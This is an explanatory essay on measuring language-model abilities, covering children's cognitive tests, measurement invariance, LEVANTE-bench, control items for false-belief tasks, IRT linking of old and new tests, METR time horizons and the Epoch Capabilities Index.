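The 2026 paper also proposes that AI systems first reach a basic level of general ability, then specialise in fields such as mathematics, and finally show they can perform in real settings such as driving. This order may be sensible for building a household robot, but it isn't necessary. As the paper acknowledges, chess programs became experts without learning to tidy a desk.

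### Using human development without copying its order

The taxonomy that Fang and colleagues published in July 2026 makes a more modest use of human development. It has 14 areas of ability, divided into 91 subskills and arranged in three layers:

| Layer | Areas |
|---|---|
| Primitive | Perception, attention, memory |
| Constructed | Meaning in language, language in context, reasoning, emotion, theory of mind |
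| Integrative | Metacognition, social interaction, planning and decisions, creativity, cultural competence, moral reasoning |

Fang and colleagues placed each area according to how early it develops in people and which other abilities it depends on. When the two criteria conflicted, they gave more weight to dependence on other abilities. They don't claim that models develop in this order, and they haven't tested whether the proposed dependencies hold.

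The list is still useful for finding gaps in a test. Fang and colleagues used it to sort 15,934 research papers on language models. Reasoning and meaning in language each appeared as a direct topic in more than a fifth of the papers, while six of the 14 areas appeared in fewer than 2%. A designer can sort the items in a draft test the same way, to check that any gap, such as having 300 items on reasoning and none on theory of mind, is deliberate.

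Human development also suggests which abilities might depend on others. In the taxonomy, moral reasoning draws on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. To judge whether Ann did wrong by giving Ben a cake containing nuts, a model needs to work out whether she knew about his allergy. The designer can write one question about what Ann knew and another about whether she deserves blame, then see how often models answer only the blame question correctly. Many such cases would count against the dependency, though finding none wouldn't prove it.

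Piaget's tasks are also a good source of items. *Sex Differences in Piaget's Water Level Tasks* describes the water-level task, in which children draw the surface of the water in a tilted container. They have to realise that the surface stays horizontal, which Piaget expected them to do immediately at about age nine. A designer could give a model the same task in words or pictures, and vary the shape of the container. Whether such an item measures the same ability in a model as in a child is a separate question, known as measurement invariance.

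In a measurement sequence, each later item contains the whole of an earlier one. Brainerd criticised such sequences as evidence about children, but they can be useful in a test because their order has a logical basis that doesn't depend on any theory of childhood. For example, one item might ask where Tom put his key, and the next where it is after Tom moves it twice. The designer still has to check for shortcuts, such as always naming the last place mentioned.

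For abilities without such a link, the designer has to order the stages by the models' results. Conservation of amount, weight and volume could start as three separate stages, as they are for children. If models do equally well on all three, the designer can merge them, and if they do worst on weight, it should go last.

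## Does a score on a children's test mean the same for a model?

A test has measurement invariance between two groups if test takers with equal ability have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they belong to.

False-belief stories show how this can fail. In the Sally-Anne story, Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it. A child who hears the story for the first time has to work out what Sally believes. A model may have read it many times in training, along with the answer. Suppose a child and a model are equally good at working out what other people believe, and get these invented results:

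| | Child | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sally-Anne story, many attempts | 60% | 98% |
| New stories with the same logic | 60% | 60% |

The new stories work the same way for the child and the model, but the Sally-Anne story doesn't. A tester who used only that story would wrongly conclude that the model understands beliefs much better than the child does.

It is hard to tell from published results whether a score on a children's test means the same for a model as for a child. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 solved 75% of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that newer reasoning models do well even on modified versions of the Sally-Anne story, but warns that this might be because the story is famous.

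### How to check for invariance

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, use a simple formula for the score on an item:

score = α + λ × ability + noise

Here α (alpha) is the expected score at zero ability, and λ (lambda) is the number of points each unit of ability adds. Under full invariance, α, λ and the noise are the same in both groups.

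Suppose λ is 10 for both children and models, but α is 20 for children and 40 for models. A score of 60 then means an ability of 4 for a child but only 2 for a model. Their scores aren't comparable, but their gains are, because ten more points mean one more unit of ability in either group. Psychologists call this weaker property metric invariance. Even metric invariance may fail for a famous story. If a model can recite the answer, its α is high and its λ is close to zero, so its score hardly depends on ability.

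Nobody can observe ability directly, so researchers estimate these values from the answers of many test takers in each group. Sühr and colleagues point out that it's unclear what would count as a representative sample of models, because many of the thousands of public models are variants of a few originals.

Personality and attitude questionnaires offer an easier check, because they often contain opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". *GYROval* (2026) reports on a comparison of 56 models with people on 29 psychological instruments. Among people, scores on the two kinds of statement correlated at −0.69 to −0.82, as expected. Among models, the correlations were +0.61 to +0.81, so models that agreed more with one kind of statement also tended to agree more with its opposite.

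The total score can hide this. On a scale from 1 to 5, a program that always answers 4 gets 4 points for each ordinary statement and 6 − 4 = 2 for each reversed one. If the test has equal numbers of each, the program's average is 3, which is close to the human average on many personality traits.

### What equal accuracy leaves out

Ability tests rarely have opposite statements, but a tester can compare which items are hard and which wrong answers people and models give. In this invented example, a group of children and a model both average 50%:

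| Item | Children | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Count 12 dots in a picture | 90% | 10% |
| 3 + 4 | 80% | 60% |
| 6 × 7 | 20% | 70% |
| 1/2 + 1/4 | 10% | 60% |

A teacher can reasonably assume that a child who scores 50% on this test can count, but would be badly wrong to assume the same about the model.

Wrong answers can also give clues about the method. A child who answers 2/6 to the last question has probably added the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately. A model that makes the same mistake on many such sums may be using the same faulty rule, but if its errors follow no pattern, it probably isn't.

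### LEVANTE-bench

Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, compared models with children in all three ways: by task, by item and by error. Their data, from an international project on how children learn, contain 309,108 answers from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12. Of these children, 1,020 lived in Colombia, 339 in Germany and 188 in Canada. They did up to six multiple-choice tasks:

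| Task | What the test taker does | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Identify and compare numbers, do arithmetic and fractions | 4 |
| Matrix reasoning | Choose the picture that completes a 3 × 3 pattern | 4 |
| Theory of mind | Answer questions about the beliefs and emotions of people in a story | 2 to 4 |
| Mental rotation | Tell a rotated shape from its mirror image | 2 |
| Sentence understanding | Choose the picture that fits a sentence | 4 |
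| Vocabulary | Choose the picture that fits a word | 4 |

All 22 models accept images. Nineteen are open models with 256 million to 38 billion weights, and the other three are GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered every item at least ten times, with the options in a different order. The children had taken adaptive tests, so the researchers used item response theory to estimate how each child would have done on the items that child hadn't seen.

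**Tasks.** Larger models were more accurate, and task difficulty for them correlated more strongly with task difficulty for children. But even for the commercial models, this correlation was weaker than the one between two random halves of the children. The main reasons seem to be that models did very well on vocabulary and very poorly on mental rotation. With only six tasks, one unusual result can change the correlation considerably.

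Within a task, the items that were hard for models matched those that were hard for children only modestly, and the match was only slightly closer for larger models. In mathematics, children did relatively well on addition and much worse on multiplication and fractions, while models had the most trouble counting objects in pictures. In theory of mind, questions about reality, emotions and false beliefs differed in difficulty for children, but models did about equally well on all three. If a designer used these three kinds of question as stages, their order would reflect difficulty for children but not for models.

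**Errors.** Two models can be right equally often but make different mistakes. Here are invented results for one item:

| Answer | Children | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 25% | 5% |
| C | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| D | 5% | 5% | 30% |

Tan and colleagues measured such differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over the options of (children's share × log(children's share / model's share))

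The divergence is zero if the shares are identical. Here it is 0.02 for model X and 0.45 for model Y, so X's answers are much more like the children's.

In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, larger models best matched higher-ability children, while the smallest models best matched lower-ability children, who were often younger. In vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the match depended more on the particular model than on the children's ability.

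The match with younger children is weaker evidence than it seems because, as in DEVBENCH, it may partly reflect the number of mistakes rather than the kind. The measure also penalises models heavily for never choosing an option. If a model chooses option D 5% of the time, as the children do, it has a 60% chance of never choosing it in ten runs. Tan and colleagues replace such zeros with a tiny number, which adds about 1.2 to the divergence, nearly three times model Y's total. This may make strong models, which answer more consistently, look less like young children than they are.

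The mental rotation test has the opposite problem. All the models scored close to chance, yet their answers diverged fairly little from the children's. With two options, a model that guesses has a divergence of only 0.08 from children who are right 70% of the time. Changing the prompt didn't reliably improve the scores. The best result in a separate trial of prompts, 62.7%, wasn't statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the model's tendency to pick one position. Specialised vision networks can solve such problems, so the poor scores don't reflect a limit of computer vision in general.

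The items are available online, so some models may have trained on them. The theory-of-mind task also has only a few dozen items. Developers of well-known image-and-text models hadn't released training checkpoints, so the study compares finished models of different sizes. It therefore can't show whether any model develops like a child during training.

### Lessons from infants and animals

Infants and animals can't explain how they solve a task, so psychologists have had to find other ways to rule out shortcuts. In *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, Frank (2023) argued that researchers should use these methods on models. In a thread that April, Frank wrote that a study needs at least dozens of items with repeated answers to each, several prompts, a control condition, and a reason to think that the task measures the ability. The items should also be new to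 the model.

Mitchell (2025), in *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, a talk at the AI conference NeurIPS, made a similar case, which Mitchell developed in the article *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* (2026). The principles, as set out in Mitchell's written account of the talk, are to:

1. watch for one's own tendency to see human qualities in machines
2. use control experiments to test other explanations
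3. vary the items
4. investigate how the system gets its answers
5. separate performance from competence
6. analyse failures and take negative results seriously.

The best-known example of why control experiments are needed is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An official study in 1904 judged the ability genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that the horse failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if it couldn't see the questioner's face. It had learned to stop tapping when the questioner's expression changed. Testing the horse only on new sums would not have exposed this, because it would have got those right too.

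A 2007 study of infants had a subtler problem. The infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and nearly all then reached for the helper. Other researchers noticed that the climber bounced happily at the top only after being helped. When they made it bounce after being pushed down instead, the infants preferred the puppet that had pushed it. The original study's lead author disputed this experiment, but a replication in 37 laboratories, published in 2024, found no significant preference for the helper.

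Even correct answers can be worth analysing. Mitchell's group gave coloured-grid puzzles to people and three reasoning models, and asked for the rule as well as the solution. When people solved a puzzle, they gave the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. The models received the colours as arbitrary numbers, and some of their rules relied on the numerical values.

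### A control condition for one item

Here is how a designer might add controls to an invented false-belief item:

| Version | Story and question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Mia puts her scarf in the red box and leaves. Leo moves it to the blue box. Where will Mia look for it? | Red |
| True belief | The same, but Mia watches Leo through the window. | Blue |
| Photograph | Mia photographs the scarf in the red box. Leo moves it to the blue box. Which box is it in in the photograph? | Red |
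| Reality | The first story, but the question is where the scarf is now. | Blue |

A program that always names the first box, or always names the last, gets two of the four right and so can't pass the whole set. The boxes differ only in colour so that a model can't rely on knowing where things are usually kept. Hu and colleagues point out that a model could correctly predict that someone will look for a fork in the kitchen just because forks are usually there.

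The photograph version is the kind of control that Frank recommends. Like Mia's belief, the photograph is out of date, but it involves no beliefs. A model that fails both versions may have trouble with outdated information in general. If it fails only the false-belief version, its problem is more likely to be with beliefs.

Passing tests with both false-belief stories and outdated photographs doesn't show that a model has a special ability to understand minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) found that models solve false-belief stories partly with a general mechanism for detecting divergence. That mechanism could plausibly help with outdated photographs too.

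Variations can also make an item harder in ways the designer didn't intend. In another classic story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". If Sam can't see inside, she should believe that it contains chocolate. When researchers made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 and other models still answered "chocolate". People also do worse on such altered stories, though not as badly as the models, so the wrong answers may not mean that the models don't understand beliefs. A test taker might fail to connect "transparent plastic" with being able to see the popcorn. The designer can check this by asking separately whether Sam can see what is in the bag.

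### Performance and competence

Performance is how well a system does on a particular test, while competence is what it could do under ideal conditions. Piaget observed that infants under about nine months don't search for hidden objects, and concluded that they don't know the objects still exist. Many later researchers think infants this young do know this but forget about the object or can't coordinate the movements needed to reach it.

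Models can have similar problems. Hu and Frank found that small models did worse with more demanding answer formats. In the trial of prompts for LEVANTE-bench, the smallest Qwen model scored from 28% to 57% on mathematics, depending on the prompt. Chance was 25%, so the choice of prompt could make the model appear to know almost nothing or quite a lot.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers often question whether a model's success shows competence, but rarely whether its failure shows a lack of it. They describe three ways a competent model can fail. The task may require an unrelated skill, the model may not get enough computation before it must answer, or another process, such as recalling a memorised answer, may interfere.

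Test conditions can also favour people. In one study, people did better than models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

A dispute about letter puzzles shows how hard it can be to settle such questions. If "abc" changes to "abd", how should "pqrs" change? GPT models did well on puzzles like this but much worse when Mitchell and a colleague gave them an alphabet in a different order, while people did about equally well on both. The pair took this as evidence that the models' analogical reasoning wasn't robust. The researchers behind the original result replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models were bad at.

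That reply is plausible, but someone could explain away almost any failure this way. The reply becomes more convincing if removing the extra demand restores the score. Here, a tester could number the letters of the new alphabet. If the models then solve the puzzles, counting was probably the problem.

### Does the method have to be human?

Hu and colleagues argue that tests of theory of mind should focus on whether a model uses the same computations as people, rather than whether it gives the same answers. They compare a model with a multiplication table that gains an entry whenever it gets a problem wrong, so that its score keeps rising without it ever learning to multiply.

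Millière and Rathkopf agree that a table of memorised answers isn't competence. But they argue that a model with a general method for addition is competent, even if people add differently, as long as the method works on new and varied problems.

For most staged evaluations, it is better to judge a model by whether it answers correctly than by whether it uses a child's method. A company that wants a model to add up invoices needs correct totals, including on unfamiliar invoices, and has no reason to care whether the model carries digits as a child does. Requiring a human method would underestimate what the model can do. The method does matter to a psychologist who wants to use the model to explain how children learn addition.

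A model doesn't need to resemble people as closely to predict their behaviour as it does to explain it. In *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models*, Shah and Varma (2025) argue that a model can help with prediction if its pattern of performance matches people's, even if it works differently inside. A school publisher, for example, might use one to predict which questions eight-year-olds will find hard. The modest agreement between models and children on LEVANTE-bench items suggests that current models would often get this wrong, at least without further training on children's answers.

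*GYROval* notes that some researchers consider strict measurement invariance too demanding for comparisons between cultures, and that a well-known index of human values doesn't meet it across countries. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) requires it when researchers interpret a difference in scores as a difference in the underlying ability. A developer who only wants to know whether a new model solves more items than the old one doesn't need to show that the test works the same way for models and children.

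Comparisons between models still need care. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models and help track progress, but point out that extra training on legal questions could raise a model's MMLU score without making it more intelligent. Similarly, training on false-belief stories could raise a theory-of-mind score without improving how a model deals with people.

### Which uses survive the objections?

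Each objection rules out some uses of children's tests but leaves others intact:

| Objection | Sound use | Unsound use |
|---|---|---|
| The model may have read the items | Writing new items with the same logic | Treating success on a famous item as proof of reasoning |
| Different items are hard for children and models | Comparing models, with stages ordered by models' results | Giving a model an age, as CogLM does |
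| Extra demands may hide ability | Measuring what a model can do in a particular format | Concluding from one failed format that the ability is missing |
| The model may use an unhuman method | Testing whether it can do varied new tasks, or predicting children's answers after checking the match | Explaining how children think |

A children's test also has to be the right difficulty for the models. In LEVANTE-bench, mathematics has a ceiling effect for GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got every item in the item-level comparison right. Mental rotation has a floor effect for all the models. Matrix reasoning is more useful for tracking the strongest models because it is still difficult for them.

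## How can progress be followed once models outgrow the hardest stage?

Matrix reasoning won't stay difficult for long. Once the leading models reach the ceiling of the top stage, the designer has to add a harder stage or write a new test, and either change interrupts the record of progress. If a 2025 model scored 85% on the old test and a 2026 model scores 40% on the new one, the two scores don't show how much better the newer model is, or even whether it is better.

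### Linking an old test to a new one

Exam boards have the same problem with people, because they need new questions every year but want scores to keep their meaning. They address it by linking, which uses something two tests share to convert results from one test to the scale of the other. Livingston explains in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory* that testers can use item response theory (IRT) to work out the scores on a new version of a test without waiting for data from people who take it.

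Because the zero of an IRT scale is arbitrary, the tester has to find the shift between the two scales. Suppose a new test repeats four items from the old one, and researchers estimate their difficulties from each test's results, using the one-parameter model:

| Shared item | Difficulty, old scale | Difficulty, new scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1.0 | −2.1 | 3.1 |
| X | 1.6 | −1.3 | 2.9 |
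| Y | 2.4 | −0.6 | 3.0 |
| Z | 3.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 |

The first three items are about 3 units higher on the old scale than on the new one. The newer models did much better on item Z than their results on the other three would suggest, perhaps because it had leaked into their training data. The shift between the scales is 3.0 without item Z and would be 3.25 with it.

A new model with an ability of 2.0 on the new scale therefore has an ability of 5.0 on the old one. If the best older model had an ability of 3.5, the gain is 1.5 units. The older model would have about an 18% chance of solving an item that the new model has a 50% chance of solving.

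Four shared items are too few in practice, since the result depends heavily on whether the tester keeps item Z. Under the two-parameter model, the old and new scales can differ in their units as well as their zero points. If the shared items span two units on the old scale but one on the new, each new unit equals two old ones.

A tester can link the old and new tests through shared models instead of shared items. The tester runs several older models on the new test, and the differences between their ability estimates on the two tests give the shift between the scales. Leaked items matter less with this method, but the older models must be able to solve some of the new items, and companies regularly withdraw old models. Open-weight models are useful here because anyone can keep a copy.

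With either method, the tester should link the two tests before the newest models reach the old test's ceiling. It makes sense to reuse the old top stage as a lower stage of the new test while some models still fail part of it. Error grows with each link. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.2 units, a chain of four links has a standard error of 0.4 (0.2 × √4).

### METR's time horizon

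A linked score still means little to anyone who doesn't know the test. METR, the research organisation whose tasks BRIDGE uses to convert difficulty into human time, reports its results in hours and minutes instead. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation:

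1. Skilled professionals attempt each task as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the human time is two hours.
2. The model attempts each task six times, using tools. METR checks the runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a falling S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
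4. The time at which the curve crosses 50% is the horizon.

The curve has this formula:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human minutes)

Here α depends on how able the model is, and β is how much each doubling of the task's length lowers the log-odds. Suppose α is 4.2 and β is 0.6. At 50% the log-odds are zero, so log₂(human minutes) is 4.2 / 0.6 = 7, and the horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. The same curve gives these predictions:

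| Human time | 16 minutes | 32 minutes | 128 minutes | 512 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 86% | 77% | 50% | 23% |

This model's 80% horizon is only 26 minutes. The two horizons are further apart when the curve is flatter, and the choice between them can change which model ranks higher. In METR's first measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, compared with 2 hours 53 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a slightly longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes compared with 27.

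A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long a model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do whatever an employee does in two hours. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who don't know the project, and its tasks have clearer instructions than most real work.

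The 50% is also easy to misread. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found a similar pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted the same task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If the chance of success depended only on the model and how long the task takes a person, the figure would be about 60%.

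If a company has a particular two-hour task, GPT-5 will therefore probably either succeed consistently or fail consistently, rather than succeed on half its tries. A few trials will usually show which.

### What happened when METR changed its tasks

METR had to extend its test from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

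METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks, so these models can serve as a link. It left out some of the others because companies had withdrawn them, or because very old models such as GPT-2 would have needed major changes to the software that gives them tools. These are the 50% horizons for five of the shared models:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
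| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 34 times as long as GPT-4's on the old tasks and 89 times as long on the new ones. Switching to the new tasks also cut the estimated time for horizons to double, among models released since 2023, from 165 days to 131. METR had also changed the software that runs the tests, but it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs and found that the software explained only a small part of the difference.

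A horizon in hours depends on which tasks are in the test, even though an hour is a fixed unit. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. But most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, so some of the changes may be noise.

METR used its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 without adjusting them, and combined them with the new estimates for other models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. This method assumes the three models would have had the same horizons on the new tasks, which is doubtful because the estimated horizons of both GPT-4 versions fell sharply.

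### Running out of long tasks

The extended test was nearly too easy within weeks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Cotra reports that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

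In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. When METR added the model to its chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used.

The intervals are so wide because METR can't find the point where a model's success drops to 50% without tasks that the model fails. When few such tasks are left, one faulty task or one lucky run can move the estimate by hours, and choices in the analysis matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a single mistake in the fitting method lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' horizons by less.

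In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's ability. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR couldn't establish a limit.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It added tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6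 months.

The open-ended tasks leave more room for improvement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But a program can't easily mark work like this, so the results depend on human judgement.

Measuring how long people take on longer tasks is also expensive. METR usually has about four people attempt each task, so 30 tasks of 40 hours each would take 4,800 hours of expert work, even if nobody failed. A commenter in the online discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat* suggests cheaper methods, such as having AI judges estimate how long tasks would take people, but expects many of the measures that replace time horizons won't be in human hours.

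### Is every doubling worth the same?

METR assumes that each doubling of the time humans need for a task makes it harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve and found that difficulty for models hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted success on held-out tasks better than the straight line did, mainly for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

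The curve could have another flat or steep part beyond 30 hours, where the analysed tasks end. Nobody can tell until models have attempted many longer tasks. BRIDGE relies on the same straight line, so its conversions have the same weakness.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's ability from their IRT fit, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to horizons calculated with the straight line. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of models' ability than of their time horizons in minutes.

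The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in the human task times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If METR's testers were all faster, or all slower, than average by as much as people typically differ from each other, each horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time would stay the same, because the error would multiply every horizon by the same number.

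The trend could still be distorted if METR recruited more skilled people for its harder tasks, because the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's horizons mostly cover software, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to track general ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the index, which the research organisation Epoch AI now calculates from 41 benchmarks. Scores from models tested on several benchmarks link the easy benchmarks to the hard ones.

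Here is an invented example with two benchmarks:

| Model | Benchmark P | Benchmark Q |
|---|---|---|
| K | 50% | Not run |
| L | 88% | 12% |
| M | Not run | 50% |

If scores follow the one-parameter model's curve, model L's 88% on P puts it two units above P's difficulty, and its 12% on Q puts it two units below Q's. Q is therefore four units harder than P. Model K is level with P and model M is level with Q, so M is four units above K, although they have never taken the same test.

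The same example shows why scores move when Epoch adds results. Suppose a fourth model takes both benchmarks and scores 88% on P and 27% on Q. These scores place it two units above P and one below Q, which suggests that the benchmarks are three units apart instead of four. A fit that gives equal weight to the two models that took both benchmarks puts the gap at 3.5. M's lead over K therefore shrinks by half a unit, although neither has answered any new questions. A new benchmark can have the same effect, because it adds another comparison between models.

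*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that Epoch fixes the zero and unit of its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort at 150. Those two scores stay fixed, but other models' scores can still change.

In November 2026, Epoch's newsletter reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied the record. Fable 5.2 scored 24 points above GPT-5, a larger gap than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

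An ECI of 174 has no meaning by itself, so Epoch AI publishes curves that convert ECI values into expected benchmark scores. Its *Interpreting ECI* lists actual scores for a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142, which got 78% on practice problems for the AIME mathematics competition and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

A model with the highest score may still be unable to do a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

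Some benchmarks are easy for people and hard for models, so *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries four abilities instead of one. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can show which model is better but not by how much. The ECI gives distances between models, but their size depends on the curve shape Epoch assumes, so its ranking is safer to use than a claim that one model improved twice as much as another.

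### Scales with a description for each level

ADeLe's scores don't depend on which other models researchers test, so they are well suited to tracking progress over long periods. The best scores among 21 models rise almost linearly with release date for most groups of abilities, with attention the main exception.

ADeLe's volume scale rates items by human working time. Above the lowest levels, each level represents tasks that take roughly ten times as long as those one level below, so a linear rise on this scale over time means exponential growth in the length of tasks models can handle. This growth agrees with METR's trend, although the two measures use very different tasks.

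The analysis also compares the models with 13- and 14-year-olds, using 183 questions from the TIMSS school assessment and the share of students who got each one right. It defines an imaginary strong student who solves every question that at least 20% of students solved, and no others. Models overtook this student between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on all seven groups of abilities that had enough questions.

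No real student has such a tidy pattern of answers, so this is a rough reference point. The comparison also assumes measurement invariance, meaning that the questions measure the same ability in models as in students. The comparison is better evidence that models have moved past school-level questions than that they think like teenagers.

ADeLe is less useful for measuring the best models, because they now score above 5, the level of its hardest items, on every group of abilities. The 21 models also include no version of Claude, and the items use only text and no tools.

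The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, grades cybersecurity tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them, up to the level of an expert with more than ten years in the field. In December 2025, the institute reported that leading models completed about half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. It had also tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks.

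Most employers understand a grade such as "apprentice" more easily than an ECI of 142. But the grades can't show how fast models improve, because tasks that require ten years of experience aren't ten times as difficult as tasks that require one. There is also no obvious name for a grade above the best human experts.

### Choosing a way to continue the record

| Approach | Stability | Meaning | Room at the top |
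|---|---|---|---|
| Linked stages | Depends on the shared items or models, and errors add up | What the items in each stage require | Until models pass the newest stage |
| METR's time horizon | Changes with the tasks and the analysis | Human working time, mostly on software | Needs longer tasks that models still fail |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Any new result can move other scores | Rank and expected benchmark scores | Can grow with each harder benchmark |
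| ADeLe | Other models' results have no effect | A written description of each level | Scores above 5 are extrapolations |
| UK institute's graded tasks | Depends on keeping the tasks and grades the same | Human experience in one field | Ends with human experts |

All of these approaches still need harder items. The ECI can place a model on a scale that began years earlier, but only if some benchmark in the index still separates it from competing models. METR can measure a time horizon of a week only if it has tasks that take people a week.

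For a staged evaluation, linking is usually the best choice because the tester can keep the existing stages and add new ones above them. A rubric can help place the new top stage before any model passes it, and human times for a few tasks in each stage make the scale easier to explain. When a model has both old and new results, publishing both is better than replacing the old numbers without comment. METR's table of shared models is an example.

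The tester should also save every answer to every item, along with the exact model version, prompt, tools and computing limits. The tester can then refit the link between the old and new tests whenever a fault is found, such as a leaked item that has to be removed. Total scores alone are not enough to do this.
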